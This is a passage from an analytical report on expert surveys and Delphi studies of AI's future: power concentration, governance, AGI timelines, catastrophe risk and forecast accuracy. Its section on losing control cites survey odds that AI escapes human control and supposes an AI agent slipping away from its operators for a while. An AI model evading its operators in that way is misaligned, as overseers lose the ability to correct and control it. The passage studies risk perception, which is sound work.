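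### Two sliders for 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations received 362 responses to its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, between 30 April and 16 June. The questionnaire begins with two sliders that run from 0 to 100.

| Forecast for 2035 | 0 | 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI capabilities | Two or three actors can build frontier systems | Dozens of actors can develop them independently |
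| International AI governance | All major countries follow common rules, with enforcement | Each major country has its own competing framework |

Frontier AI means the most advanced AI that anyone can build at the time. Respondents therefore had to judge who would be able to build the leading systems of 2035. Building those is much harder than matching the best systems of 2026.

Most respondents gave AI governance a low score for coherence. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reverses the scale when reporting these results, so a higher score means more coherent rules. More than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50, and 52% gave one below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29. The answers form one broad cluster around 30, so either average describes a typical respondent fairly well.

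On capabilities, 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60.

CFR combines the ends of the two scales into four possible futures:

| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated capability | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| Diffused capability | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Fewer than 20% of respondents expected coherent governance, so more than 26% must have expected "Contested Hegemony" and more than 34% "Fragmented Multipolarity". Most of these experts expected governments to fail to set common rules, but they disagreed about how many developers those rules would have to cover.

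### Why an average would mislead

The distribution below is invented, but it matches the percentages that CFR published for capabilities.

| Score (0 = two or three actors, 100 = dozens) | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0–19 | 22% |
| 20–39 | 19% |
| 40–59 | 10% |
| 60–79 | 24% |
| 80–100 | 25% |

Hardly any of the experts expected something halfway between the two extremes, perhaps ten or so frontier developers, so the mean of about 52 is misleading on its own.

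The median does not help either. In this example it is about 58, also in the middle range, where there were few answers. It is also unstable, because it would have dropped below 40 if 40 of the 362 respondents had moved from the upper group to the lower one.

Respondents thought that binding global rules on AI, if they emerged, would most likely start with an agreement between the United States and China. If there were only two or three frontier developers, that agreement might cover all of them. If there were dozens, many would be outside it, and the two governments would need to bring in other countries or find a way to stop the rest. A plan for the average would suit neither case, so a government should prepare for both. It should also treat the 54% majority as close to an even split, because even in a random sample of this size, 54% could easily occur by chance if opinion were evenly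 divided.

Brandt and Segal call the respondents "opinionated" but also report that they had little confidence in their predictions. Both can be true because the slider recorded a best guess, not a probability. Someone who chose 85 might have thought diffusion only slightly more likely than concentration, while a choice of 50 might have meant that the respondent expected ten developers or had no idea.

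### Whether beliefs about scaling explain the split

Brandt and Segal suggest that the split may arise because respondents disagree about scaling laws or because they have different ideas of what counts as diffusion. Their shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls the scaling explanation likely and does not mention the other.

Scaling laws are the observation that AI models improve at predictable rates as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. If this continues, leading models will keep getting more expensive and few organisations will be able to afford to build them. If new methods or chips make leading models cheap, many more could build them. Segal adds in *The AI Balance of Power* that countries trying to catch up might never do so if advanced models help to build their successors.

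This is a reasonable guess, but CFR did not ask respondents about scaling, so there is no direct evidence for it. A respondent could also expect costs to keep rising and still expect diffusion, because many governments want "sovereign" AI of their own and might pay for it.

The wording of the question could split respondents into two groups even if they expect the same future. The questionnaire does not specify whether an "actor" is a country or a company. Segal describes AI as bipolar, with the United States and China dominant, but also names three American companies as the largest engines of innovation. A respondent who counts companies would therefore start from a higher number than the two reached by counting countries. Others may have overlooked the instruction that the frontier moves. Dozens of organisations might well be able to build a model as good as the best of 2026 by 2035, so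 a respondent thinking of such models would choose a high score.

CFR could test part of this with the answers it already has. In a later question, it asks whether the frontier in 2035 will most likely be a US–China duopoly, dominated by one of the two, or a "genuine multipolarity" with at least five actors. Anyone who put the slider near "dozens" and then chose a duopoly was probably counting companies on the slider and countries in the later question.

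### What would change the forecasts

CFR also asked how seven events would shift respondents' estimates if they happened within the next three years.

| Event | Who can build frontier AI | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| A government takes over a leading AI laboratory | More than 60% expect concentration | |
| A serious AI accident | More than 60% expect concentration | More than 70% expect more coherence |
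| An open-source model matches the frontier | More than 65% expect diffusion | |
| Global South countries share computing power and train frontier-class models | More than 65% expect diffusion | |
| US–China conflict or acute crisis | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect more fragmentation |
| A binding international treaty | 43% expect concentration | More than 70% expect more coherence |
| Large protests against AI | 22% expect concentration, 25% diffusion, 54% little effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |

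A treaty would make governance more coherent almost by definition, since the scale defines full coherence as common rules with enforcement. More surprisingly, up to 30% of respondents did not expect a treaty to help. Some may have pictured one that major countries ignored. Brandt and Segal were surprised by how many respondents thought a treaty would concentrate capabilities, and suggest that these respondents had in mind nuclear agreements, which limit the number of countries with weapons.

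The answers about accidents are harder to use, because CFR did not ask how likely an accident was. Suppose a respondent expects a coherence score of 20 without a serious accident and 60 with one, and gives an accident a 30% chance. Their overall forecast should be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20, or 32, the same as the survey's mean. Another respondent might think an accident almost certain but expect it to raise the score only from 20 to 32. Both would say that an accident leads to more coherent governance. A government that believed the first respondent would draft rules now, ready to propose after an accident, but if it believed the second, it would conclude that such rules had little chance even then.

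Brandt and Segal write in their summary that more than 70% of respondents consider an accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents had only judged what an accident would do if it happened.

The summary also overstates an answer about poorer countries. Brandt and Segal report that 64% of respondents think the Global South can benefit meaningfully only if developers move away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power. But respondents were choosing the most likely mechanism if new paths to development emerged there, and none of the four options mentioned such a shift. The closest option was that AI becomes cheap and widely accessible, which could also happen if a few companies sold access to very large models at low prices.

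Among respondents, 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states because of AI, and nearly 70% expected frontier laboratories and large technology companies to gain the most. Most (68%) thought productivity gains would go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI.

### One organisation's network

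CFR recruited respondents by emailing its individual and corporate members and the members of its Council of Councils, a group of foreign policy institutes from several countries. Brandt and Segal present the results as experts' expectations, not as a representative sample. They do not say how many people were invited, so readers cannot calculate the response rate. About a third of respondents, 119 people, answered only the first two sections, so the results on standards, treaties and leverage come from roughly 240 people.

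Among respondents who gave their location, 84% were based in North America, 5% in Europe and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. At most a handful were based in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East, so the forecasts for the Global South come almost entirely from people based elsewhere. The sample was also old. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35. The oldest respondents leaned towards diffusion and younger ones towards concentration, so a younger sample might have reversed the 54% majority for diffusion.

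Respondents generally rated themselves as more familiar with foreign policy than with AI. On a five-point scale, 73% put their familiarity with international relations at 4 or 5, compared with 39% for technical developments in AI. Their background is therefore more useful for judging whether Washington and Beijing will sign a treaty than for judging what a frontier model will cost to build in 2035.

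### A survey of national security practitioners

IST looked for people with significant experience in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence, military planning and weapons of mass destruction. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews.

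Of the 111 respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They include former under secretaries and retired generals. About 41% of all respondents have worked in the Defense Department. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports this share as nearly half, but that is the share among those with government experience (47%).

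Officials at this level rarely appear in forecasting studies. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the report, as saying that her institute had found the group very difficult to reach.

About 32% of the invitations led to a completed survey, compared with about 15% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 10% in its survey of December 2024. But IST invited people from its own networks and people they recommended, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The results therefore describe security professionals who already deal with AI, and a typical colonel or diplomat might answer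 differently.

### AGI by 2032

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an "AGI-like" system. The median 50% date was 2032. The median 90% date was 2040, according to IST's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The median date for the step from AGI to superintelligence, AI that significantly surpasses humans in every domain, was 2038, although 20 people said it would never happen. If that median excludes those 20, the date for the whole group would be later.

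These dates are much earlier than LEAP's from the same spring. Even assuming that AGI would come before 2100, LEAP's median expert gave 2050 and its median superforecaster gave 2047.

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. IST defines AGI as having "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", but sets no test, no cost limit and no requirement to do a whole job reliably. LEAP's definition includes a performance standard for whole occupations and a cost limit. A system that could answer expert questions in any field but failed at long projects might count as AGI to an IST respondent and still fall far short of LEAP's standard.

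Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their dates are close to those of the professional forecasting community. They cite a model from the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI, which, judging by its name, is an easier milestone. The superforecasters in LEAP are also professional forecasters, but their date is 15 years later.

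Nineteen respondents also gave their three dates in an impossible order, for example a 90% date earlier than their 50% date. Two of them had reversed all three dates, and the researchers corrected those answers. For the other 17, the researchers kept the 50% dates and dropped the rest. The 2032 median therefore includes answers from people who may not have understood what they were estimating.

### The chance of losing control

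The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. As with CFR's capability slider, answers clustered towards both ends of the scale. The middle half of respondents ranged from 15% to 75%, so the median is again a poor summary of what most people think. While 39% were confident and 5% very confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, 39% were sceptical.

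The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) misstated the result in its own publicity. The median respondent put the chance of AI escaping human control within ten years at 33%, but IST's press release said that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had made the opposite mistake with LEAP's scenarios. According to Mauro, the lead author said at IST's launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although half of them put the chance at 33% or less.

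Respondents gave much lower probabilities for mass death. 26% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40% gave it at least a 5% chance. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. If the chance of losing control is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, at most about one loss of control in seven leads to a catastrophe. This is a rough calculation from separate questions, but it suggests that many respondents were thinking of milder losses of control, such as an AI agent that escapes its operators for a while, or officials who slowly stop checking an AI's work.

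### Comparing the risk with a personal limit

IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Only 56 people gave definite answers both to this question and to the question about the chance of catastrophe. Their answers, with the numbers of people worked out from the published percentages, compare as follows:

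| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

IST's headline result is that 61% of the 56 respondents in the table put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable. That is 34 people, or 31% of the full sample, and it combines the first two rows. Elsewhere Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents believe the risk exceeds their limit, but the table shows that fewer than half did. The nine people in the middle row chose the same range for both the risk and their limit, and a range such as 1% to 5% is too wide to show whether their estimate was above or below their limit.

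The question is still worth asking because a government can't use forecasts of catastrophe to decide what to do unless it also knows what risk it would tolerate. Few surveys of AI researchers ask for both a forecast and a tolerable level of risk. A larger survey could ask for exact percentages instead of ranges, which would settle the nine unclear cases.

### Which uses to forbid

Respondents agreed much more about which military uses of AI to forbid than about the probability of disaster.

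| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
| AI may not start military actions that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

A government could adopt the nuclear limits without deciding whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 20%. The other limits have weaker support, and a ban on autonomous cyber operations might conflict with the use of AI in cyber defence, which 73% of respondents named among the best military opportunities. Although 61% supported arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the safeguards they considered. Several pointed out in written answers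 that the government has no process for turning a warning sign into a decision.

Very few people answered the sections on particular weapons, with only 25 answering the questions on chemical and biological weapons. Of those 25, 33% thought AI already made bioweapons meaningfully easier to develop, and another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years. Mauro reports that one contributor at the launch gave the combined 70% as the share who thought AI already did so.

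### The role of the Future of Life Institute

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began the project in October 2025 "with support from and in partnership with" the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025). FLI campaigns on AI risk, and its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely.

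The project's main idea closely matches FLI's campaign. The project's founders wanted a "Compton constant" for AI, named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, has urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence in the same way. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news story copied on News Sniffer, Tegmark argued that a figure agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. After IST published the project's results, FLI's Hamza Chaudhry called them a "wake up call for policymakers".

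None of this shows that FLI influenced the answers. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which supplied two of the report's four authors, helped refine the questions. Several results also fit poorly with FLI's message. Among respondents, 72% named misuse by adversaries as a top-three threat, while 39% named people gradually handing control to AI. On the balance between speed and safety, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

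The partnership more likely affected which questions IST asked and which answers it emphasised. The press release opens with the comparison between estimated and acceptable risk, which is based on answers from 56 people. The 96% agreement on nuclear decisions appears much further down.

### Questions about power, and questions left out

AI researchers usually forecast what AI will be able to do and when. The Council on Foreign Relations asked instead who will be able to build it, who will set the standards and who will gain leverage. Foreign policy experts have more relevant knowledge on these questions, and foreign ministries need the answers whether or not AI can do every job by 2047.

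But CFR did not ask when AI would reach any particular level of ability. Two people could both expect three frontier developers in 2035, one because those developers have built superintelligence and nobody can catch up, the other because progress has stalled and most competitors have gone out of business. They would set the slider to the same number, although the two futures call for very different foreign policies.

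The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, did ask about a milestone. In its *Welcome to 2036*, 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". The think tank also compares answers to different questions. For example, 70% of respondents who expect the United States to be the leading military power also expect it to keep its alliances, compared with 49% of the rest. If CFR added a question about AGI to its next survey, it could check in the same way whether the people who expect concentrated power are also those who expect the most capable AI.

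When IST asked about AGI, it asked which limits respondents would propose, but not whether they expected the US government to adopt them. Many respondents have held the kinds of jobs in which officials make or advise on such decisions. Their forecasts of what the government will do might be more informative than their dates for AGI, and researchers could check those forecasts within a few years.

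## Delphi studies on AI risk and governance

Participants in a Delphi study can revise their answers after seeing other people's, which the foreign policy and security professionals had no chance to do. Two recent studies used this method on AI. In one, 272 experts estimated how likely AI was to cause various catastrophes by 2030. In the other, 29 Europeans said which AI policies they wanted and which they expected to get.

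### How the method works

Researchers at RAND, including the logician Olaf Helmer, developed the method in the 1950s as a forecasting tool. It keeps the exchange of arguments that makes group discussion useful, but hides who is speaking, so that nobody defers to the most senior person in the room. A typical study has five steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel and send every member the same questionnaire.
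2. Members answer alone and give their reasons. The organisers may know who wrote what, but the other members do not.
3. The organisers send back a summary of the answers and the reasons.
4. Members answer again, and either keep or revise what they said before.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they reach a stopping point.

A Delphi study may stop after a fixed number of rounds, at a set level of agreement, or at stability, when answers have almost stopped changing. Organisers who continue until the panel agrees will either report agreement or never finish. A stability rule also allows a study to end with the panel still split.

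The original Delphi method aims for a single group forecast or an agreed position. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi for questions that have no correct answer, such as how strictly to regulate a technology. Its organisers deliberately recruit people who are likely to disagree, then try to find out what they disagree about. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, expected this version to suit AI better than a search for consensus, because AI changes quickly and much about it is uncertain.

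### 272 experts and 24 risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran the larger study in three rounds from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026. They emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a self-nomination form online. They could track responses only for people who were in the database or nominated by colleagues, and 163 of those 826 people (20%) completed the survey. Roughly 100 other participants volunteered or came through professional networks, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

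To qualify, participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, although 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

The 24 risks came from an existing classification that covers discrimination, privacy, misinformation, deliberate misuse, reliance on AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

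For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
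| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

An outcome could be classed as catastrophic on the basis of one kind of harm, even if it caused no deaths. Global democratic collapse and a worldwide loss of privacy both counted. A loss of $50 billion fits none of the levels, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test but left the level below it unchanged.

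Participants answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers did not say what those efforts would be, so one participant may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a licensing system.

Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

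| Risk | Experts in this area | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Races between developers or states | 68 | 17% | 7% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | 125 | 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | over 10% | 11% |
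| Environmental harm | 34 | over 10% | 12% |

The 22% and both 17% figures are calculated from the published reductions, so they could be off by a percentage point. The order is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlaps with the one for concentration of power (12.1% to 24.8%). The interval for false information, one of the 18 risks, starts at 8.9%, so the count of 18 is approximate too.

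All 272 participants chose the three risks that most concerned them, and no more than 27% of them picked any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, followed by concentration of power.

Participants agreed more about who would be harmed and who should address the risks. They rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers declared a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and enough people had chosen the median itself. The share choosing the median had to be more than 60% according to the main text, but more than 50% according to the supplement.

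Vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 met the standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of 3. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose 5, while a median of 3 is possible even if hardly anyone chose 3.

### Can 18 such probabilities all be right?

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). With mitigation, it would still be about 80%, based on five risks at 11% or 12% and 19 at 5%.

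The researchers warn against this calculation because they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe and the outcomes are probably correlated. At the other extreme, if every catastrophe were part of the same event, the chance of at least one would equal the highest single figure, 22%.

The categories overlap enough that the answer is well below 85%. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development and cyberattacks, which also have a category of their own. Races between developers and failures of governance are mostly causes of other harms. If a company rushed out a poorly tested model under weak regulation and criminals used it to shut down several countries' power grids, that one disaster could count under four categories.

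Different people rated different risks, so no participant had to believe all 18 probabilities. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and a panel of such specialists can produce a set of probabilities that few of its members would accept as a whole.

As a useful check, LEAP's forecasts imply about a 31% chance that by 2035 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. LEAP's figure should be higher than the Delphi study's, because its threshold for deaths is far lower and its deadline is five years later. A figure of 85% by 2030 is therefore very hard to reconcile with LEAP, while 22% is easier, particularly as the Delphi study also counts harm to democracy and privacy.

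Some participants also seem to have added up many small losses. One noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the $100 billion total would count as a catastrophe on this scale, even if society was otherwise flourishing. Comments on fraud treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. If losses are counted this way, a probability above 10% is easy to believe for several risks at once, but it refers to a large continuing cost rather than a sudden disaster.

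The figures are also means, which a few high answers can pull up. The researchers report that participants disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, so the effect could be large here.

The researchers defend their figures by saying that the numbers are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is weak support, since a factor of ten separates 2% from 20%. The 18 figures are believable as overlapping estimates of very large, loosely defined harm, but not as estimates for 18 separate disasters that each have at least a one-in-ten chance of happening by 2030.

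### A Policy Delphi on European AI rules

Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, ran its Policy Delphi between April and June 2024, when European institutions were still working out how to apply the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It invited 203 people, and 29 took part: ten from NGOs and think tanks, nine academics, seven officials from the European Commission and Parliament, and three people from industry. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, but only 12 people answered both. With about 20 answers to each question, one person's answer changes a percentage by about five points.

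In the first round, participants rated how likely and how desirable several developments were, from 1 (very unlikely or very undesirable) to 5. These are the mean scores:

| Development | Likely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI moves too fast for governments, leaving gaps in regulation | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Strong global AI governance exists by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
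| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become central to EU policy | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 2.68 | 3.33 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the columns a "desirability-probability gap". Participants rated the policies they most wanted, global governance and citizen participation, close to the neutral score of 3 for likelihood. They rated restrictions on large models, which they wanted less, as the least likely of all. The paper's conclusion that participants saw the policies they most wanted as the most improbable is therefore too strong. Support for citizen participation also had limits, as it came last when participants had to rank five priorities for AI governance, though the scores were close.

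The panel's clearest practical message was that money and staff for enforcement authorities matter more for keeping the EU's AI Act up to date than two measures lawmakers have used to make it last. Those measures are a definition of AI that doesn't refer to particular technologies and "regulatory sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision. Participants rated the importance of enforcement resources at 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for the technology-neutral definition and 3.39 for sandboxes. Eighty percent also disagreed with relying on industry self-regulation, but only one person from industry took part in that round.

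The panel was split on other questions. Some participants wanted international cooperation to focus on the safety of the most advanced models, while others thought this too narrow and worried more about a few companies gaining too much power. Participants also disagreed on whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly. They strongly favoured public computing infrastructure (4.42) and tougher competition rules (4.32), but were lukewarm about building up large European AI companies (2.79).

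The published scores do not separate officials from researchers, but the paper gives the profession of each person it quotes. One official worried that people were adopting AI faster than governments could understand its effects, and suggested regulatory sandboxes and faster policymaking. An academic replied, in effect, that the complaint about slow regulation was old and not always true, because laws set values that new technology has to respect. Another official wanted the EU to help companies comply, while an academic wanted authorities to be able to enforce the rules as well as advise on them.

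These comments suggest that the officials were more willing than the academics to accept the pace of AI as a constraint. But the paper quotes only two officials, and the academics disagreed with one another just as much. One wanted Europe to spend €100 billion over ten years on a joint AI laboratory, and another wanted Europe to stop thinking of AI as a race.

Ojanen and colleagues consider the method valuable because they think asking separately about what is likely and what is desirable exposes obstacles to policy, and because the written answers revealed disagreements that the scores had hidden. They admit that the ranking questions worked badly and that industry was underrepresented. They did not run a consensus Delphi for comparison, so the study can't confirm their expectation that the Policy Delphi suits AI better.

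They also found more agreement than they had anticipated, but some of that agreement comes from adding neighbouring answers together, even when one of them was "neutral". For example, they report "high" consensus on the likelihood of severe restrictions on large models because 41% of participants said "unlikely" and another 41% said "neutral".

### Learning or conformity

When answers move closer together between rounds, the narrower range alone does not show whether participants learned from one another's reasons or simply moved towards the majority. In the invented example below, five experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and expert A has a good argument for a low figure.

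| Expert | First round | Second round, if all move towards the median | Second round, if A's argument persuades the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| B | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| D | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| E | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 4% |

The range shrinks from 48 points to 8 in both cases. But if everyone just moves towards the middle, the median stays the same and A's argument is lost, so the group looks more certain without having learned anything new.

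Real results are harder to interpret, because good arguments on both sides can also leave the median unchanged. Moving towards the majority can be sensible too, since other informed people's judgement is evidence, but it becomes a problem when they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. People who disagree with the group may also drop out, which narrows the range of answers without changing anyone's mind.

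The Demos Helsinki study cannot show either effect, because its second round asked new questions, referred only to general findings from the first, and included seven people who had not taken part before. The participants' agreement on enforcement may be due to the choice of people to invite. Pressure to revise earlier answers cannot explain it, because they had no earlier answers to revise.

Researchers in the 272-expert study asked participants to revise their ratings, and 58 participants (21%) did not complete all three rounds. The main results are final ratings, so the best evidence of how people changed their minds is in their written comments. After reading other people's reasons, one participant raised the vulnerability of education to interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly". Another raised their estimate of the harm from competitive races. Several kept ratings they knew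 were unusual, and one moved further from the group because they believed the group had underestimated the danger of relying on AI. The researchers selected these comments partly for variety, so the comments do not show how common each response was.

Some features of the study could have influenced how participants revised their answers. The questionnaire automatically filled in each person's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. A language model also summarized the comments for participants, with the original comments shown underneath. A summary that gave one argument too much prominence could have swayed many people.

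An experiment could test whether participants change their answers because they learn from the group or because they conform to it. The organisers could randomly assign participants to see either only the group's scores or only its reasons. If the scores alone changed answers as much as the reasons did, conformity would be the more likely explanation.

Forecasters do not always converge. The two sides in the 2022 forecasting tournament were still far apart after months of debate. The 272 experts also still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds, so conformity is probably not the main weakness of their forecasts. Participants selected themselves, the categories overlapped, and catastrophe was loosely defined. These problems affected the answers from the first round, and further rounds would not have corrected them.

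## How accurate the forecasts have been so far

Most of the forecasts described above concern 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet. The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a first check. Its participants forecast 172 items, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known, and the organisers published the scores that September.

### The 2022 tournament three years later

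The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
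| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict that score. The question was settled at 94.8%, the best score by the start of 2025. AI systems won gold at the Olympiad in 2025 without solving the hardest problem. Several of them got full marks a year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

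Four unlikely results together are stronger evidence that the forecasts were too low than any one alone, since an event given an 8.6% chance will sometimes happen. If the four results were unrelated, the experts' figures would imply about a 1-in-500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000. The results were related, because they all depended on general advances in language models. But even if a single cause had decided all four, the chance could not be higher than the smallest figure in each group's column. Both groups very probably underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more.

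Across all 38 items, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. One reason is that experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their better result on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject.

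Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI tests. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but it did not outperform the rule that extends the trend.

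Forecasters' short-range accuracy was not linked to their beliefs about existential risk. This result is weaker for AI than it appears, because the accuracy score combines AI with hydrogen, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Someone could be excellent at forecasting AI and still get an average score.

### Four tasks from the 2023 survey of researchers

The task descriptions in Grace and colleagues' October 2023 survey strictly limit human help but require little proof that AI can do the task. It is enough that a leading laboratory could build a suitable system within a year.

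| Task | Year with a 50% chance | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Download and improve an open-source language model | 2028 or earlier | Almost certainly feasible |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | Done |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Proofs yes, devising theorems unclear |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | No known demonstration |

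For the first task, an AI system gets a one-sentence description and must improve a model's score on a chosen test. The best evidence is RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems from the evaluator METR that includes improving an older language model. A score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. By the end of 2025 the best AI system had scored 1.13, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. RE-Bench supplies some starting code and the score covers only five of its seven problems, so it is close to the survey's task but not identical.

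The second task gives an AI system a list of famous open problems and asks it to "solve one without more input from humans". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of computer code, and several independent checking programs confirmed it.

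That proof would not satisfy the survey's wording, because Alpöge took part throughout. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. But the survey's task requires solving only one problem without help, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September. So it is reasonable to count the task as done, three years after the survey instead of the 27 that researchers expected.

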